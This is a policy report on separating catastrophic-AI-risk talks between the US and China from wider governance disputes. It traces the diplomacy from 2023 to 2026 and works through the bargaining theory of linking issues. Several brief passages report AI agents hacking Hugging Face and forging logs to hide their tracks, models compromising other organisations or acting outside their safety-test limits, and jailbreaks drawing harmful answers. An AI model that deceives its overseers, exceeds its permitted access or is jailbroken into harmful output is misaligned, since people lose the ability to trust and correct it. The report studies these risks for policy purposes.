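# Separating cooperation on catastrophic AI risk from wider AI governance with authoritarian states

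## The proposal and the US–China AI talks so far

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since May 2024 their governments have held occasional official talks on AI's dangers. The results are modest. Each side has affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The talks have revived an old diplomatic question about how much a democracy should cooperate with an authoritarian government when both face the same danger.

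Some researchers and officials want democracies to work with authoritarian states on a short list of dangers that threaten everyone, such as AI-assisted bioweapons or AI systems that escape human control. The talks would exclude all issues that depend on political values, including speech, privacy, surveillance, the state's power over its citizens, and the contest over who writes global rules for AI.

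### What goes in and what stays out

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives a detailed version of the proposal. Its opening list covers AI models that help attackers break into computer systems, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable models whose errors could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. On each of these, technical officials from the two governments would compare how they test models before release and how they "red-team" them (have specialists attack a model to find its faults). They would also compare methods of alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend) and of keeping models inside safe environments. The list does not name loss of human control, which is covered only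 through the discussions of alignment and safe environments.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep American export controls on AI chips out of the talks, along with China's policy of releasing its models openly and any Chinese request for access to the strongest American models. China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization would proceed separately, if at all.

Supporters of a narrow agenda disagree about how much it should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want no bargaining. Each side would describe its own practices and improve them for its own reasons, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with two more ambitious proposals. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, would have the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden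 administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. McGuire also wants chip controls tightened and kept out of the safety talks. A narrow agenda can therefore include hard bargaining, as long as the governments exchange one safety commitment for another and not for concessions on chips or tariffs.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also supports practical cooperation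 alongside competition.

### Terms

In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, by accident or misuse. A terrorist group using a chatbot's instructions to make a pandemic virus would be an example of misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that nearly 700 rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), running on OpenAI's models, hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to hide their tracks. It would have been a full loss of control if nobody had been able to stop them.

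Value-laden governance covers AI rules that depend on contested political values, such as rules on speech, privacy, surveillance and state authority. One example is a law restricting which political questions a chatbot may answer.

Separation, or compartmentalization, means dealing with one issue independently of the rest of the relationship. In the week of 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on Monday, and the US and Chinese presidents discussed keeping AI under human control on Thursday. Linkage is the opposite: progress on one issue depends on the other side's conduct or concessions on another. MacCarthy and Schonander describe and reject a linked deal in which Washington would let China buy more powerful chips and Beijing would restrain its open models in return.

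Legitimacy is the belief, at home or abroad, that a government or its rules have a right to be accepted. US–China talks would confer legitimacy, whatever their agenda, if officials in a third country came to see Chinese censorship rules for chatbots as a respectable model because American officials had met with the people who wrote them.

### Which states

The proposal applies in principle to any authoritarian government, but nearly all the writing on it concerns China because of the country's AI capabilities. Chen reports that over the summer of 2026 Chinese firms unveiled products that they compared with Mythos, the American model that had alarmed Washington and Beijing that spring. Almost all Chinese models are also open source, so anyone can download and alter them, and a dangerous ability in one could spread beyond any government's control, including Beijing's. Rules on catastrophic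 risk that excluded China would therefore leave much of the danger unaddressed.

Russia matters mainly where AI affects nuclear weapons, and as a hard test of whether cooperation on any subject can be kept separate from a war. This is because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and is at war in Ukraine, but has far less economic weight than China. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) puts its economy at barely a tenth of China's and notes that sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West. Other authoritarian states have minor roles, the Gulf monarchies as hosts of large data centres and North Korea as a likely user of AI in cyberattacks.

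### From Bletchley to a pause, 2023 to 2025

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. China, whose invitation had drawn objections in London, signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States. Later that month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and their governments agreed to hold formal bilateral talks on AI.

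Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the participants. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

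MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch in which Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The official list does not fully fit that account, since several of the Chinese bodies on it deal with technology every day. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a better explanation, that the technical ministries attended only in support and the two governments had come for different purposes. China treated the dialogue as part of a steadier relationship with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. On this reading, sending more engineers would not have solved the problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial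 Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of the talks as modest.

The best-known result of the period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the episode as a model for later understandings because neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's.

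No official AI dialogue took place for more than two years after Geneva, a gap that Xiao calls remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, during that gap. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites a participant in the handover who said he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them more laissez-faire and not particularly interested.

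### The return to talks in 2026

An announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026 changed minds. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to a group of organisations that wanted to repair their systems first, and the group grew to 150 members in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Alarm followed in Washington and Beijing, and quiet discussions began about an emergency channel. Days before Trump's state visit to China, a senior American official said the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in other areas.

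Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, aimed at keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Preparations ran through the summer, partly through unofficial channels in which former officials and business figures sounded out each side. Chen reports that by early September the American wish list included joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and a request that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Washington also wanted to raise distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one, because it accused a Chinese company of copying Anthropic's work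 that way. Distillation is a dispute about commercial property and technological lead at least as much as about safety, so the agenda had begun to widen before the talks started.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a day of economic and trade consultations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and adds in a single closing sentence that they also discussed AI. Chen's sources had expected the talks to be only about AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials did discuss some of the planned topics, including exchanging risk information and early warnings of threats.

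Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight, after tariffs and narcotics. The two governments established an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, scheduled its next exchange for November and agreed to create a bilateral channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level arrangements.

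The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It was their third meeting that year. Bessent had promised beforehand that it would advance the new dialogue, which he expected to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. In the speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he still described the incident channel as agreed rather than operating.

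The American and Chinese accounts of the result differ. Bessent said on his return that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, so for now the evidence for it rests on the American account. In the readout, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. The readout also does not mention a November session of the AI Dialogue.

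Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. In a joint declaration, the three repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Reuters reports no comparable exchange with Putin.

A fourth meeting should follow soon, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, gather in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). On 5 December, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported Trump's statement that Xi would attend (*Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Tariffs are the pressing issue there, since the US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

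### Talks without global rules

The Trump administration talks to Beijing about AI risk while opposing international regulation of AI. At a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina around the start of September, American officials urged other members to avoid writing rules for the technology. After the Washington summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control. Euronews covered this contrast in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also approved of "guardrails" that day, which is compatible with these positions only if the word means understandings between the two governments, without rules that bind companies or third countries.

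Rivalry explains much of the position. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes forceful joint action very difficult. The administration also prefers voluntary measures at home. Its June 2026 executive order invites companies to submit their most advanced models for a cybersecurity review before release, and by early September the administration had not published the criteria. Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates such models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.

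China's own position is less consistent than it looks. It signed the Carolina Principles, which came out of the North Carolina meeting and discourage AI-specific regulation. Four weeks later, its foreign ministry spokesman again called for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, and in the same statement offered to continue the bilateral dialogue (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

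American policy thus only partly matches the proposal. The proposal separates catastrophic risk from political values, whereas Washington accepts bilateral talks but refuses global rules, whether they concern censorship or runaway AI systems. MacCarthy and Schonander are comfortable with that, since they want even a future multilateral forum to stay strictly non-regulatory. Anyone who believes that catastrophic risk calls for binding limits on every country that builds advanced AI will find the American approach inadequate.

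### Where the positions divide

Much depends on whether a separate channel can survive a crisis. The lapse after 2024 is weak evidence either way, because it seems to have been caused by a new administration's lack of interest rather than a clash over another issue. A confrontation over Taiwan would be a real test. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xi's appeal for cooperation on AI comes right before his warning that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

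Critics also ask what an authoritarian government gains just by taking part. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, judged that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status" in Shenzhen. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Xi had strengthened his standing through the year's three summits while Trump gained little. These judgments concern public, ceremonial meetings between leaders. The case for separation depends heavily on the assumption that closed sessions between specialists on testing methods have no such effect.

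Supporters and opponents of separation also disagree about whether the agenda can be kept narrow. The Geneva talks strayed into trade, the New York session took place within trade talks, and the American side brought a complaint about copied models to the 2026 dialogue. Supporters can reply that poor preparation caused this and that a standing body with a fixed remit would correct it. Opponents suspect that the topics can't be kept separate, because the knowledge that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and because governments disagree about what counts as a danger.

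Finally, a joint text may not keep political values out. In the Shenzhen declaration, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, more than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

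## The case for keeping catastrophic-risk talks separate

The Shenzhen declaration combined nuclear risk with the legal immunity of state officials. Advocates of separate talks want to avoid such combinations when governments discuss AI risk. They argue that some AI harms cross borders and would hurt both sides, so each government has its own reasons to guard against them, whatever the other does. In their view, these precautions do not require either side to trust the other's values, and every contested issue that officials add to the agenda gives someone a reason to walk out.

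### The four steps

An attacker can use an AI model developed in another country. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that someone could use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid from "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They cite American government tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download. Standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety controls) drew harmful answers 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how models from the American company Anthropic compromised three other organisations in July 2026, and how models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot later acted outside the limits of their safety tests. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a practical interest in how well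 the other country's companies test their models.

Governments have also started to take precautions without any deal. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), compares their rules. A Chinese standards committee and a South Korean law single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and an American draft bill would set a similar threshold. The US government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab also requires tests for extreme risks before release. Knight and Singer report that the lab examined 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

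This is good evidence that the two governments fear some of the same things, but weaker evidence that they will act. The American review is voluntary, and Knight and Singer say that talk about AI risk is still more common in China than concrete policy. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to build a bioweapon, but he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States. The GCSP's list of shared dangers also includes mass persuasion, which officials could hardly discuss without discussing speech.

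Sheehan (2026) makes the fullest argument about trust in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calling trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". American officials need not believe a Chinese counterpart who says that his government takes a risk seriously, because they can usually tell during a dialogue whether anyone on the other side has thought hard about it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the 2026 arrangements in the tradition of Cold War confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and they do not change the balance of AI power.

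Not everyone accepts that so little trust is enough. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a channel would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Sheehan's argument addresses the worry about broken promises, since nobody makes promises in these talks, but not the worry about theft. Even Xiao, who supports the talks, thinks they need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make progress.

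The case for a short agenda rests partly on the 2024 Geneva talks, which the Chinese side used to complain about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander expect similar trouble if Washington uses safety talks to press China over its open models, because Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argues that chip controls should stay in the economic channels that already handle them. Because the two sides "will never agree" on censorship, Kimmel wants Washington to pursue the contest over values outside the safety talks, by developing countermeasures at home and promoting American AI abroad.

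Some Chinese experts also want a narrow agenda. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes the scholar Cai Cuihong, who wants talks limited to high-risk issues so that "AI security" does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. In the state-owned China Daily, a commentator named Teng calls cooperation on shared risks "responsible self-protection" and says it is not a concession. Kelly also says it is not a concession in *Ahead of Beijing*, an American account of unofficial talks in China.

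### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing why

Legal theory calls this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement. In the paper of that name, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often settle a case without settling the principle behind it. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Two judges might both rule that a city must allow a protest march, one because she values free expression and the other because he thinks a ban would cause more disorder.

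*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. US–China diplomacy has so far produced mostly abstract phrases. Both presidents can say that AI must stay under human control while disagreeing about which systems that covers. The case for separation depends more on agreement on practices, such as a method for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because engineers can follow a method whatever their governments believe.

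*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it, to AI policy. It recommends such agreements when people urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem, but their disagreement looks intractable or there is too little time to reason it through. The most encouraging precedent it cites is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the paper is about two groups of researchers who all wanted responsible AI policy, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with the dangers of much more advanced AI. The United States and China have no comparable common purpose, and no court above them to settle their next dispute, as Sunstein's litigants do. The theory makes it plausible that rivals can agree on a practice, but gives little reason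 to expect the agreement to last.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, argues, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, that misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures often obstruct cooperation more than real differences of ethical principle do. It adds that cooperation does not require the same standards everywhere. If this is right, exchanges between rival states that work without trust are especially valuable, though mistrust may also keep officials from holding them.

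### An example: screening for pathogens

Suppose a democracy and a one-party state both require AI companies to screen requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The democracy fears a terrorist attack and otherwise wants to leave companies and their users alone. The one-party state fears that an outbreak would cause unrest and weaken the party, and it already makes companies filter political content.

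A democratic and an authoritarian government both want a chatbot to refuse when a user asks how to make a flu virus spread more easily, and their officials can compare ways to measure how much help it would give. Knight and Singer describe one method, the wet-lab proxy study, in which researchers with different levels of skill attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task in a secure laboratory. Examiners then measure whether an AI assistant makes the researchers faster or more accurate than published literature alone does. Both governments gain from running such studies well, and neither has to explain why it cares about the result.

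China and the United States both already address some catastrophic AI risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China's official AI Safety Governance Framework covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. American government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests biosecurity as an early subject for the two countries, though they rate the chance as only "small but genuine".

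Governments don't need to bargain over a precaution that each would keep even if the other dropped it. Stopping AI systems from giving people pathogen recipes is one such precaution, because both governments, including the one-party state, have potential attackers at home.

The governments' different reasons start to matter once a company has a record of the refused request. The democracy might require a court order before the police can see the user's name. The one-party state might send the name straight to its security services, along with the names of people who asked about a banned protest. Each government can keep its own rule while officials only compare tests. If they also agree to warn each other about suspicious users, political values return to the agenda, because the democracy has to decide which names to hand over and what may happen to those people.

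### Technical exchange, crisis procedures or negotiated limits

Supporters of separation differ over how much the two governments should try to agree on. Their proposals fall into three groups, which differ mainly in how much one side's precautions depend on the other's.

Technical exchange depends least on the other side. Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risk because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". The talks are meant to improve both sides' skills and let each see what the other is doing. Americans could share their experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, and Chinese officials could describe their system for registering and testing models. Some of the American knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan would favour sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability.

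That last item shows how hard it is to exclude politics completely. Sheehan says that the United States should not copy Chinese rules, many of which conflict with American free-speech values, but could learn from the regulatory machinery behind them. Chinese regulators first used that machinery to control online information, and later applied it to labels for AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots.

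Advocates of exchange also disagree about its aims. MacCarthy and Schonander say the parties should not even aim for shared norms. Knight and Singer want common safety baselines, and compare the two countries to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but follow the same safety standards. The comparison implies more than voluntary exchange, because regulators can ground an airliner that fails to meet the standards.

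Crisis procedures require both sides to take part, since a warning line is useless if only one side answers it. Triolo's red lines, as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him, would be part of a "crisis management mechanism" and would also cover biosecurity, "model theft" and use by third parties. Model theft is partly a commercial dispute, so even this agenda extends beyond catastrophic risk. MacCarthy and Schonander would delay red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

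Asia Society's analysis, which builds on Triolo's work, predicts that channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures starting with cybersecurity and biosecurity will develop over a year or two, rather than a treaty or a purely technical exchange. The main practical obstacle is an "expertise-authority gap". For example, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates leading companies' models but cannot stop a release, while China has no body with clear authority for the task. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

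The channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is much more limited. According to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, it is for now an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Yang also questions the comparison with the Cold War hotline, because a handful of states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places, whereas AI spreads through companies and downloads. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for disease.

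Negotiated limits on AI development depend more than other approaches on what the other side does. A country that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, so each wants proof that the other has slowed too. MacCarthy and Schonander present McGuire as a supporter of this approach, but in his own article he argues against an agreement now. He thinks China, which he put about eight months behind the United States in spring 2026, believes it can catch up and so has no reason to accept limits. He also thinks any deal would be impossible to verify and that Beijing would probably break it.

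McGuire argues for "maximum pressure", with tighter export controls to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept mutual limits, and would fear being caught if it cheated. Until then, a narrow dialogue could at least build relationships. The plan assumes that controls can widen the gap. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in July. That counts against the assumption, although American officials suspect that Chinese firms copied from American models.

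Others want limits sooner. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September summit to start creating time for safety work to catch up. Kimmel describes a more ambitious scenario, Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, but calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and warns that Beijing may see them as a covert attempt to contain China.

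Verification is also difficult. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which negotiators could count when they limited fleets between the world wars. Computing power comes closest, but a threshold that identifies which models need testing does not reveal what the other country is training in secret.

Experience of official talks seems to lower expectations. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in US–China dialogues, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The people from unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the respondents largely through professional contacts, and 13 people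 are too few to settle the matter, but their answers are some evidence for starting with a narrow agenda.

### Chip controls outside the talks

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire all want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks, but for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the controls as a separate question. Sheehan thinks that a government that improves safety only to win looser controls will do the work half-heartedly, and says the United States should walk away if looser controls are all Chinese officials want. McGuire thinks the controls will eventually make Beijing agree to terms. His strategy still links chips to safety, since he would use the controls to change what China accepts on safety, but he would never offer to loosen them in exchange.

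Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Bessent making a similar point about American strength, that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. The same article cites Triolo's complaint that a policy memo from Anthropic did not explain why deeper work on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If Triolo and Xiao are right, keeping chips off the agenda is not enough, because the dispute over them will still affect whether the other side attends.

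At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks even though Washington had tightened chip controls three days earlier. This supports McGuire's argument only slightly, because the Chinese readout did not mention the next session of the AI Dialogue.

### Whether exchange alone changes anything

Critics can argue that technical exchange adds nothing when a government would take a precaution anyway, and that talks without commitments will not persuade a government that would not otherwise take it.

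Sheehan replies that a government may want to be safe without knowing how. Even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so he thinks improving both countries' ability to do so matters more than having them make the same promises. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he also argues that the most important measures for now will be domestic.

Talks also give each side information about the other. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none, and may cut their own to keep up. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials make a less cooperative version of this argument, saying that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say little.

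Knight and Singer offer a precedent from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. It did so without a treaty or any concession in return, which is evidence that Beijing can adopt outside standards without a bargain. But a public scandal prompted the change, not a dialogue between officials, and Knight and Singer say only that the rules match Western ones "at least on paper".

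Some advocates see talks as a first step. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues that "frameworks rarely precede conversations; they codify them," but considers it uncertain whether the talks will lead to verifiable treaties, as early nuclear diplomacy did. The GCSP article notes that international rules on civil aviation and nuclear safety also grew from narrow, practical measures. Singer (2026) argues that there will never be a good time for US–China diplomacy on AI, so waiting for better relations would mean waiting indefinitely.

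These replies address a lack of knowledge better than they address competition. Exchange helps a company that does not know how to test its models, but not one that cuts its tests short for fear of being overtaken. The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree. Trump has rejected the idea. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They would probably need negotiated limits of a kind that McGuire thinks China will not yet accept.

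## The case for bargaining across issues

Some analysts want to bargain with the issues that supporters of separate talks would exclude. China wants advanced chips, foreign markets and access to the strongest American models, and these analysts think Washington should ask for something in return, such as a tougher safety agreement or better treatment of Chinese citizens. Some would delay bargaining until the democracies have formed a coalition that controls the chips and the best models, so that they can set terms from a position of strength.

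### How linkage can help

In a 1979 article in *International Organization*, the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett noted that governments can rarely just pay each other to accept an agreement, so a deal with large overall gains can fail because one side would lose from it. If negotiators tie it to a second deal that favours the losing side, both may come out ahead. The negotiation scholar James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can create terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also destroy such terms where they already exist.

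An invented example shows both effects. A democracy and an autocracy are discussing a safety accord that would have each test new AI models for their ability to help with bioweapons. Compared with no deal, the accord is worth +5 to the democracy and +2 to the autocracy. The democracy would also like the autocracy to stop using AI to track dissidents. That concession is worth +4 to the democracy and −6 to the autocracy, whose rulers fear losing power. For simplicity, the example adds the values of different issues together.

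| Proposal | Democracy | Autocracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accord alone | +5 | +2 | Passes |
| Rights concession alone | +4 | −6 | Fails |
| Accord and concession tied together | +9 | −4 | Both fail |
| The same package, if the accord is worth +8 to the autocracy | +9 | +2 | Could pass |
| Accord tied to a sale of chips | −2 | +8 | Both fail |

If the two issues are negotiated separately, the accord passes and the concession fails. If the democracy insists on both or neither, the autocracy would gain 2 from the accord and lose 6 from the concession, so it refuses, and the democracy loses an accord it could have had. The package could pass if the autocracy valued the accord at more than 6. At 8, for example, it would come out ahead by 2. The democracy could also ask for less. Even with the accord worth only 2, the autocracy might agree to a concession that meant a smaller loss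 than that, perhaps the release of a few prisoners.

Even the successful package reduces the two sides' combined gain, if the numbers are in a common unit such as money. Together they gain 13 from the accord alone but only 11 from the package, because the autocracy loses more from the concession than the democracy gains.

A deal to slow down AI development is a better candidate for bargaining across issues. Suppose a slowdown is worth +8 to the democracy, which is ahead, and −3 to the autocracy, which would be stuck in second place. The autocracy wants advanced chips, which are worth +6 to it and −7 to the democracy. Neither proposal would pass alone, but together they leave the democracy with +1 and the autocracy with +3. Separate talks could not produce this agreement, which is a problem for supporters of separation who accept that technical exchange may not be enough. However, the example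 overstates the benefit of linking the two issues, because extra chips would also make it easier to cheat on a slowdown.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the same difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so to get a mutual deal Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress. Unlike an offer of chips, which makes agreement more attractive, this threat makes refusal worse. If the autocracy would lose 5 by refusing and only 3 by slowing down, it does better to sign. McGuire's "maximum pressure" relies on similar reasoning, with a longer wait before the bargain.

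### Whether the other side believes the threat

A package deal works only if the other side expects to get nothing by refusing. In the version where the accord is worth +8 to the autocracy, accepting the package gives it +2. But if the autocracy rejects the rights concession and the democracy signs the accord anyway, the autocracy gets +8. The democracy has good reason to sign because it would lose 5 by walking away. A government that has described runaway AI as a danger to everyone will struggle to convince anyone that it would abandon a safety accord over another issue.

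The autocracy should therefore accept the package only if it thinks the democracy is more than 75% likely to actually walk away. At exactly 75%, refusing gives the autocracy a 25% chance of +8, which is worth the same as a certain +2. The democracy also takes a risk if it binds itself to walk away, because it gets 9 if the autocracy gives in and nothing if it doesn't. It would need to be more than about 56% sure that the autocracy will give in to prefer that risk to a safe 5.

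Governments can make such threats more believable. A legislature can write the condition into law so that negotiators cannot drop it, as Congress did in 1974 with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade privileges to freedom to emigrate. A government may also accept a loss now to protect its reputation in later bargains. Both methods look much less attractive when a failed deal could lead to a pandemic.

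Threats are also easier to believe when carrying them out would do little harm to the government making them. A warning about a runaway AI system protects both countries, so refusing to send one hurts both. Chips and access to powerful models are easier to withhold. Anthropic, for example, lost little by turning down the Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. Goldstein and Salib's threat is also fairly believable, because many people in Washington want to slow China's AI progress anyway. But for the same reason, Beijing may doubt that the throttling would ever stop, even after it had accepted limits.

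### When the autocracy adds the demand

An autocracy can link issues as well. Suppose it will sign the original accord only if it also gets the chips, which are worth +6 to it and −7 to the democracy. The democracy would then lose 2 overall, so it refuses, and neither side gets the accord that both wanted. In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about chip controls, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

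A smaller demand might hurt the democracy more, because it could succeed. If the autocracy asked for less advanced chips, the democracy would lose 4 by granting the request but still gain 1 overall, so it might agree. The autocracy can hold out more easily because it gives up only 2 if the talks collapse, while the democracy gives up 5. Linkage therefore tends to favour the side that cares less about safety. That side is China if McGuire is right that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about catastrophe.

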